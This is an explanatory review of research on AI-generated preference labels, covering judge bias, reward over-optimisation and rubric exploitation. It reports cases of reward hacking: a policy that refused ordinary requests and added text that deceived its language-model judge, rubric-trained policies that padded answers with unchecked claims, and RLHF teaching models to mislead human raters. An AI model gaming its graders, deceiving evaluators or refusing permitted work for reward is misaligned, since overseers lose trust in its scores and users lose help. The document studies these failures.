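The judges were little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so recognition probably doesn't explain why they favoured those answers. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4 per cent of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

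If the model that labelled the training pairs also grades the finished policies, it may favour the policy trained on its own labels, which would make comparisons between AI and human labels less trustworthy. Sharma and colleagues used the same model for both tasks. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by having people rate the policies.

### Similar mistakes across developers

Models don't need a common developer or teacher to make the same mistakes. One way to measure the overlap is called error consistency:

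$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect by chance from their accuracies. In the invented example above, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for the policy's answers and either judge's verdicts is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The policy and the independent judge are both right in 640 cases and both wrong in 40, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is also 0.68 and $k = 0$. For the related judge, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.88 and $k$ is 0.63.

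In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They measured the models' similarity from the multiple-choice answers and had nine judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

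The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.

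A judge from another developer may also become less independent as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ. They also note that these are correlations, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without making it worse.

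A less capable judge can teach a policy something useful if it has learned different things. In the same study, small models trained for a particular task labelled data for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when its errors differed from the labeller's. The small model got some test questions right that the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. When the larger model trained on the small model's labels instead, it got 42 per cent of these questions right.

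### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges agreed with human experts considerably less on questions the judges couldn't answer correctly themselves than on ones they could. Giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person helped a lot. A weaker judge with a good reference could agree with people more often than a stronger judge whose reference came from a model.

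In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. The grades a language model gave also differed substantially from the examiners'. This doesn't establish that missing legal knowledge caused the difference, but it is a reason to check a judge on a subject before using its labels there.

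That check is needed even when agreement on ordinary chat is high. A strong judge can answer most chat questions, so its overall agreement rate is weak evidence of how well it judges the few it can't answer.

### Position and length

Judges are also swayed by features unrelated to who wrote an answer. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of cases. A judge choosing at random would do so in only half, so these judges were responding to the order itself. They picked the first answer 78 per cent of the time. The problem varies widely between models. In the news summaries from 2024, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 per cent of cases and Llama 2 in 89 per cent.

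Averaging the results from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, can't recover the judgement that the bias overrode, so many of these pairs end up as ties, from which the reward model learns nothing. But averaging still raised the mean accuracy of 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks from 57.7 to 62.5 per cent in Mukherjee and Sitaram's *Opening LLM Judges* (2026).

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders doesn't correct a bias towards length or polish, because a longer answer is longer in either position. In a deliberately misleading part of the LLMBar benchmark, the answer that looks better is the worse one, and the shorter answer is correct 80 per cent of the time. Averaging lowered accuracy there from 48.3 to 45.6 per cent, because position bias had been partly hiding the judges' bias towards longer answers.

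The judges' internal activations apparently contained better information than their verdicts reflected. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on those activations, and it reached 84.6 per cent on the same pairs. Some of that accuracy came from learning that shorter answers win on this test, but the classifier still reached 68.6 per cent after the team removed the influence of length and other surface features. Because the classifier learned from human labels, this method gets more out of human data but still requires it.

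Developers can also train a judge to ignore these features. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge partly on pairs that differed only in features such as answer order, length and formatting. The judge's agreement with human labels rose from 69.6 to 76.8 per cent. A version trained without the stage aimed at these biases still reached 75.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training.

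### What human raters miss

Human raters have known biases too, some of which resemble those of judge models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people's recorded preferences tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall ratings gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and that an assertive tone made raters less likely to notice factual errors.

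Human raters' mistakes can also start out independent of the policy's and come to match them during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people with limited time checked answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, they judged more of the policies' answers correct, but the answers weren't more accurate. They missed more of the policies' errors because training had favoured the kinds of errors they tended to miss.

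People and models can also share mistakes from the start, because popular misconceptions appear often in the text that models learn from, and an ordinary rater may believe them too. On such questions, replacing a judge model with a crowdworker may not help much, but an expert or a reliable source would.

Human labels are also inconsistent. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers in language processing gave the same label, including ties, to only 66.5 per cent of 400 pairs. The team had already excluded a third annotator for poor quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that human labels on MT-Bench agreed 64.6 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably random error and some a real difference in preferences.

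AI feedback can reduce the random part of rater error, because an AI judge's labels are more consistent than people's and a developer can cheaply run each pair several times. It is less likely to remove the biases that raters share. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. A general chat model may also inherit such biases through RLHF. A likely example is flattery, which the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings favoured.

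### A different judge or a reference answer

Using a judge from another family should remove most of the preference for familiar style. In the experiments above, that preference amounted to 3 to 8 points between families, and more when the judge had written the policy's training answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging alone, but warns that overlap in training text may preserve some of the bias. If a developer has no suitable outside judge, adjusting the scores can help. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on its output. The rate at which it wrongly favoured those models was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly rejected them. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt did not help.

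Using a judge from a different model family helps less with errors caused by missing knowledge. In the opening example, the independent judge approves 40 of the 200 wrong answers. If a second judge is just as accurate and its errors are also independent, the two will both approve only 8. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, they will both approve all 40. Real judges fall somewhere between, and the findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that capable models are closer to the second case than one would expect from their having different developers. A developer can test this before collecting labels by giving the policy and several candidate judges the same questions with known answers and comparing which ones they get wrong.

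A reference answer supplies knowledge that the judge lacks, so it can help even when every available judge has the same gap. Reference answers clearly improved the policy in the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. A judge can use one reference to grade any number of answers to the same question, which takes less human work than comparing them all. The reference has to be correct, though, and like a rubric it is less useful for tone or creative writing. If a model closely related to the policy writes the reference, it may contain the mistake that the judge was supposed to catch.

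## Training a policy hard against an AI-made reward

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor target for training. If it greatly overrates one answer in a thousand, its accuracy on a benchmark hardly changes. But a policy trained against it writes thousands of answers and learns to repeat the highest-scoring ones, which may be the overrated kind.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several ways this can happen. The simplest is that selecting for high scores also selects for errors. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

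$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Picking higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but on average by only half the increase in score.

The quality of a policy's answers can stall or fall when they stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in those pairs, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

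### True reward rises, then falls

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model instead. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with the gold model, treating its scores as the truth.

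Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the curve was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. For reinforcement learning, the table uses invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

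| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 (the peak) | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 81 | 9.0 | 1.09 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

At a divergence of 81, the policy has lost about 40 per cent of its peak true reward. Its scores from the small reward model would still be rising, roughly in line with $d$.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training pairs also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models did barely better than guessing. The usual penalty for drifting didn't improve the true reward at any given distance and had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

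Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of only 1.8, compared with 10 for best-of-60,000. This weak optimization may help explain why benchmark scores in the study by Malik and colleagues predicted best-of-16 results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

Methods that skip the separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

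### How much more labels help

AI labels are cheap enough that a developer can buy far more of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how much this helps. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models on them. With $M$ labelled pairs and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

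$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

More labels therefore help only if the policy is allowed to move further, and vice versa. Lambert estimates that the money for 33,000 human labels would buy at least 3.3 million AI labels. If the improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, it would be about 20 per cent larger with the AI labels. This is a rough guide, because the fitted curves also included a constant.

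The pattern held when the team added random errors to a third of the labels. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, or reweighted those answers to imitate reinforcement learning, rather than training a policy. They didn't test human labels.

In both gold-reward studies, the labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can differ from what people want, which their curves don't capture. Collecting more AI labels can't correct a judge's systematic errors.

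### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that scores every new answer during training avoids the problem of an outdated reward model, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are harder to exploit. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to give the same scores and used them to train three kinds of policy for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

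Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up over-optimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting.

The gold scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judges' agreement with the gold judge before policy training didn't predict this difference. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

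| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' results under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Over-optimised |

A policy built on Llama-3.1-8B learned to get high gold scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusals as correct. The researchers discovered this by reading 100 of its answers, which showed the pattern consistently. The scores rose slowly at first, then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, so the researchers could have missed the problem in a shorter experiment.

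The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also a language model, and the policy had learned to deceive it. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't help. The policy also scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Both judges come from the same developer, so this result doesn't show that the deception would work on other developers' models.

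Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned high gold scores only if those judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's errors along with its standards, so that both gave high scores to the same bad answers. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their results show that a second judge can miss over-optimisation completely, even when it is much larger than the judge used in training.

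### Rubrics: bad checking and missing criteria

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checking answers against the rubrics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel and were not used in training.

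Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini as checker | GPT-OSS-120B as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong checker, the score was still rising at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak checker about as much. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting a partly met criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

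Better checking didn't fix the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong checker, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

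The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly list things to include. These criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while checks for errors and unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. A policy can therefore score higher by adding more claims, even if some are wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, because they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics. The panel consists of models, so its judgments can't establish which answers people would prefer.

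This finding makes HealthBench gains harder to interpret, including those in the earlier study by Gunjal and colleagues. HealthBench's own rubrics give 76.1 per cent of the weight to things an answer should include. A policy's HealthBench score can rise while a judge without a rubric rates its answers worse overall.

Developers can watch for some of these problems without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak checker, the training reward kept rising, so developers couldn't have used it to tell when to stop.

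### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much a judge's credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 remove everything needed to meet one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion 82.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8 per cent of the time. As policies trained on HealthBench with these judges, their rewards rose but their scores from stronger judges fell. This happened even though physicians had written the HealthBench rubrics.

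In their method, also called MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The policy receives only the lowest. If the judge gives 1.0 for meeting the criterion but 0.1 for the content being present, the credit is at most 0.1. The method also revises unclear criteria and changes their weights as the policy's errors change.

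MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over standard training with a fixed judge. It beat the best competing training method by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered scores by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two other medical tests. Retraining with the final rubric held fixed recovered only 5 and 21 per cent of the improvement on those tests, which suggests that the rubric has to change along with the policy.

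*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer is poor, a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. The cycle repeats up to seven times. On nine sets of answer pairs, the resulting rubrics identified the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics a model wrote directly. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

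The policies trained with these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged the policies, and the team didn't measure how much undeserved credit they received. The models that repair a rubric can also miss the same fault as the judge that later applies it.

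### When a model judges its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the policy as its own judge. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and is then trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The trained model writes and scores the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues reported improvements over three rounds, which are too few to show whether such a loop eventually stalls or drifts.

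Repeated rounds can help when each one brings new information. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of covering the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh gold labels each time:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

With the invented values used earlier, one round of distance 9 gives a true reward of 1.09, while three rounds of distance 3 give 5.05. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. It also depends on labels from the gold standard, which a model that judges itself doesn't provide.

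In the extreme case, the judge's reward depends only on the policy's own probabilities. In the earlier example of such a reward, one round of training moved a 60 to 40 split to 69 to 31. If the trained policy becomes both the judge and the reference model after each round, the next two rounds move the split to 84 to 16 and then 96 to 4. Training raises the probability of the answer the policy already favored, without adding any information about which answer is better.

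Lee and colleagues showed that a prompted judge can do better than this, using a judge and a policy that started as the same model. But those gains may stop, and the model's own scores may not show when. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) for the concern that when a model grades itself on rubrics, its gains may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

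### Do human-trained reward models hold up better?

A reward model trained on human labels also predicts its labellers' judgments imperfectly, and a policy can exploit the errors. No person sees the policy's new answers during training unless the developer collects more labels. People also miss some faults, and RLHF can teach a policy to produce faults of that kind. Human labels therefore don't guarantee that a reward model will be hard to exploit, but their errors may differ from those of a judge model related to the policy.

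In the few direct comparisons, people rated finished systems. The tie that Lee and colleagues found and the close result in video between constructed pairs and human preferences therefore don't show which system's quality would have fallen first under heavier training.

In the study by Kundu and colleagues, human comparisons largely fixed a policy that had become evasive, but they also added helpfulness as a goal. This result therefore also leaves open whether the source of the labels made the difference.

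A fair test would be to train two reward models from the same base model on the same response pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and then train a policy against each. People would rate the policies at several distances from the initial policy, including well past the point where ratings are expected to peak. If ratings peaked earlier or fell faster with the AI-labeled reward model, the tie found by Lee and colleagues would hold only for moderate training.

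## Disagreement among people

Most of the studies so far treat "what people prefer" as a single target, but people often disagree. A set of human comparisons can show how often raters disagreed about a pair of answers and, if it identifies the raters, which answer each one preferred. A judge model's label for the same pair is a single number, which doesn't show who prefers which answer.

### A split of 60 to 40

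Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about disciplining a child. Everyone in one group of 60 prefers answer A, which recommends firm rules, and everyone in the other group of 40 prefers answer B, which recommends talking things through. A confident judge might give A a probability of 0.98, while a calibrated judge would give it 0.60, the share of people who prefer it.

| Record | What it holds | Score gap in favour of A |
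|---|---|---|
| Individual human choices | 60 people in one group chose A, 40 in the other chose B | Depends on how the developer uses them |
| Pooled human reward model | A wins 60% of the time | 0.41 |
| Confident judge | A wins 98% of the time | 3.89 |
| Calibrated judge | A wins 60% of the time | 0.41 |

The calibrated judge loses nothing compared with the pooled human reward model, because neither records who preferred which answer. Both would give the same number for a 60–40 split as for 100 people who all leaned slightly towards A. Over many prompts, it matters who is in the minority. If the same 40 people are outvoted every time, a policy that always gives the more popular answer never gives them the one they want, but if the dissenters change from prompt to prompt, everyone gets their preferred answer about 60 per cent of the time.

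Training the policy can also erase disagreement that the reward model has preserved. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, a reward gap of 0.41 produces a policy that gives A 60 per cent of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 98 per cent of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. The confident judge's gap also produces 98 per cent, but at $\tau = 1$.

Calibration is also hard. A judge's probability of 0.6 may reflect uncertainty about which answer is better rather than a forecast of how people would divide. Anthropic found in its work on Constitutional AI that judges can also be far too confident when they reason before answering.

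Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. Everyone rates their favourite 90 out of 100 and the opposing answer 10, and both groups rate a compromise, C, at 70. C has the highest average rating, 70 against 58 for A, but A beats C by 60 votes to 40. Collecting ratings would show that C has the highest average, although one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

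### How much people differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of language model answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 models in late 2023, often about their values or a controversial subject. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a slider. The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

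Model rankings depended on where the raters came from. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy. Raters also chose their own topics, but their preferences still differed when they asked nearly the same question.

No model suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice among the models offered in the opening turn. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of raters who chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that did well on average but left non-white participants worse off.

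People agreed much more about the importance of some qualities than others. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely. A tie between human and AI labels on summaries is therefore weak evidence about how the two compare on questions of value.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models, which Kirk and colleagues did not. For this study, 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers then measured how closely the difference between a model's scores for two answers followed people's average preference. The table gives rank correlations for some of the reward models and for GPT-4o as a judge.

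| Scorer | All 500 pairs | The 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, judging overall quality | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Every scorer in the table did worse on pairs where people disagreed. Some decline is unavoidable, because the average preference on a disputed pair is close to zero, which leaves little to predict. A second panel of 25 people would probably also match the first less well on these pairs, but the main analysis doesn't include one.

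The measure of disagreement has its own problem. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ people prefer each answer and $n_{\text{tie}}$ of the $n$ raters see no difference, it is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\max(n_1, n_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\text{tie}}}{n}.$$

A split of 60 to 40 gives a $D$ of 0.4. But $D$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 if everyone calls the answers equal, so nobody may have felt strongly about some "disputed" pairs. The target is also an average, so even a scorer that matched it perfectly might not show how people had divided.

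Ordinary chat models did surprisingly well on the same test. The probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave the answers correlated with people's preferences at 0.43 on all pairs and 0.27 on the disputed ones, higher than the correlations for any of the six reward models.

Even a panel of several judge models would probably understate how much people disagree. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other's preference judgements more often than people did. *Artificial Hivemind* provides less direct evidence, reporting that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much that evidence proves in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original similarity threshold just because they answered the same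 prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison.

### Asking a model to answer for a group

A developer could also tell a judge to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a religious 60-year-old woman, and collect a label for each persona. Tests of this idea have mostly used opinion surveys and similar questions, so they are only indirect evidence about choices between a chatbot's answers.

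*SimBench* (2025) reports that language models predicted the responses of specific groups less accurately than those of the general population. The benchmark score fell by 9.91 points for groups defined by religious practice and 4.97 for political groups, but only 1.24 for gender. The researchers picked questions on which groups differed most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models imitated demographic groups, and two of them gave opinions further from the real ones than a random baseline. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models told to take a position sometimes took one stereotypical of their persona's demographic group instead.

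Demographic groups also explain only part of the disagreement. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu and Collier found that traits such as gender, age and education account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in people's labels on most subjective tasks. That can still be an important difference. If 65 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of an equally large group prefer answer A, group membership explains

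$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.09,$$

or 9 per cent of the variance. The two majorities want opposite answers, yet 35 per cent of each group disagree with their own majority. A judge that always gave the majority view for each persona would get all of those people wrong.

### What human-trained reward models keep

Ordinary human preference data loses much of this information too. About 40 contractors worked on the data for InstructGPT. Kirk and colleagues criticise existing datasets for relying on small or biased samples of crowdworkers and people in technology, often with little information about who they are. Jiang and colleagues point out that typical datasets have few ratings per item, such as three in HelpSteer3. Frick and colleagues use Chatbot Arena data with only one vote per comparison. Standard training then combines everyone's choices into one score.

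A calibrated judge keeps at least as much information about groups as a reward model of this kind. It might even do better if its training text includes the views of people whom no developer hired as raters, though the persona tests cast doubt on this.

The main advantage of human comparisons is that a developer who records the raters' identities can train a separate reward model for each group or look for answers that both groups accept. A developer with only a judge's labels would have to ask people first. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses PRISM to study personalised training, reports that few datasets have the features needed for this.

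### Public input without comparisons

People can also express their disagreements by voting on principles instead of comparing answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that tried this. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants could propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

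Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the two groups' probabilities of agreeing with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. In the example of the groups of 60 and 40, a statement that only the larger group supports gets 60 per cent of the vote but has a GAC of zero. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports has a GAC of 0.74, just above the project's cut-off of 0.723.

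Huang and colleagues turned the highest-scoring statements into a constitution and trained one model with it and another with Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found them about equally helpful, with a small difference in harmlessness of 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe that difference as only just significant. Both models had also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, so the experiment still used human preference data.

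*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The GAC score partly addresses this, because either group can block a statement, but a minority too small to form a group cannot do this. The method also keeps only what people agree on. On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Where principles conflicted, the team left the trade-off to the model.

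In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) seek a variety of perspectives without asking people. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt from five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role contributes about three to seven yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3, and exact duplicates are removed. When the prompt asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ, a rubric from a single role rewards an answer for listing them all, while the combined rubric rewards an answer for explaining that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope.

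With GPT-OSS-120B, combining rubrics from different roles gave 74.5 per cent accuracy on RewardBench 2, compared with 64.4 for the best single-role method. The gain came from the different roles and not just from more criteria. A smaller model scored 51.2 per cent with five roles, but 43.9 when it wrote a single-role rubric five times and combined the results. Policies trained with the multi-role rubrics scored 32.1 on the hard part of HealthBench, against 28.7 for the next best. However, the comparison doesn't include the same judge without a rubric. In some earlier studies, a judge did better without a rubric than with rubrics it wrote itself.

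The five roles represent professional perspectives, not groups of people who disagree. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gain was smallest on PPE (from 54.4 to 57.8 per cent), the only one of the three benchmarks with votes from ordinary users. One model plays every role, and the method adds all the criteria into one score. If one role rewarded firm rules for the child and another rewarded talking things through, the result would depend on their weights, with no record of which role favoured which approach.

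### Having a say

Even if a judge could predict everyone's choices perfectly, people affected by a system might still have a claim to be consulted, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't make an election unnecessary. Kirk and colleagues describe participation as a matter of justice, valuable in itself. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea of procedural fairness, under which people may accept principles they disagree with if the principles were chosen through a fair process. People who take part can also add new options, as participants in the constitution project did by proposing their own rules, whereas a judge can only predict choices among the options it is given.

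People's preferences can be bad guides, which is a reason to limit what a vote can decide. Some participants in PRISM wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm, and others wanted things that conflict with other people's interests. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask whether some feedback should be treated as illegitimate. A judge that predicted the same preferences perfectly would also be a bad guide in these cases.

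It is also unclear whom developers should consult. A sample of US adults can't represent users elsewhere, and the developer still decides whom to invite, which proposals to remove and whether to follow the result. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation remains "thin" when the people who give feedback don't share in the benefits.

This last objection applies at least as strongly to ordinary preference labelling. A contractor who compares answers under a company's guidelines has little say over the system, and most of the people it affects have none. A public vote on principles could give people more say, even if a judge model rather than humans then labelled every pair, provided that the vote bound the developer and people could challenge how the judge applied the principles.

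## Keeping some human labels

A developer can have a judge model label most of the pairs and pay people to label a small share. Training the reward model on both sets of labels may help little, since Lee and colleagues found no benefit from doing so. The human labels can be more useful for measuring the judge's errors, which the developer can then correct.
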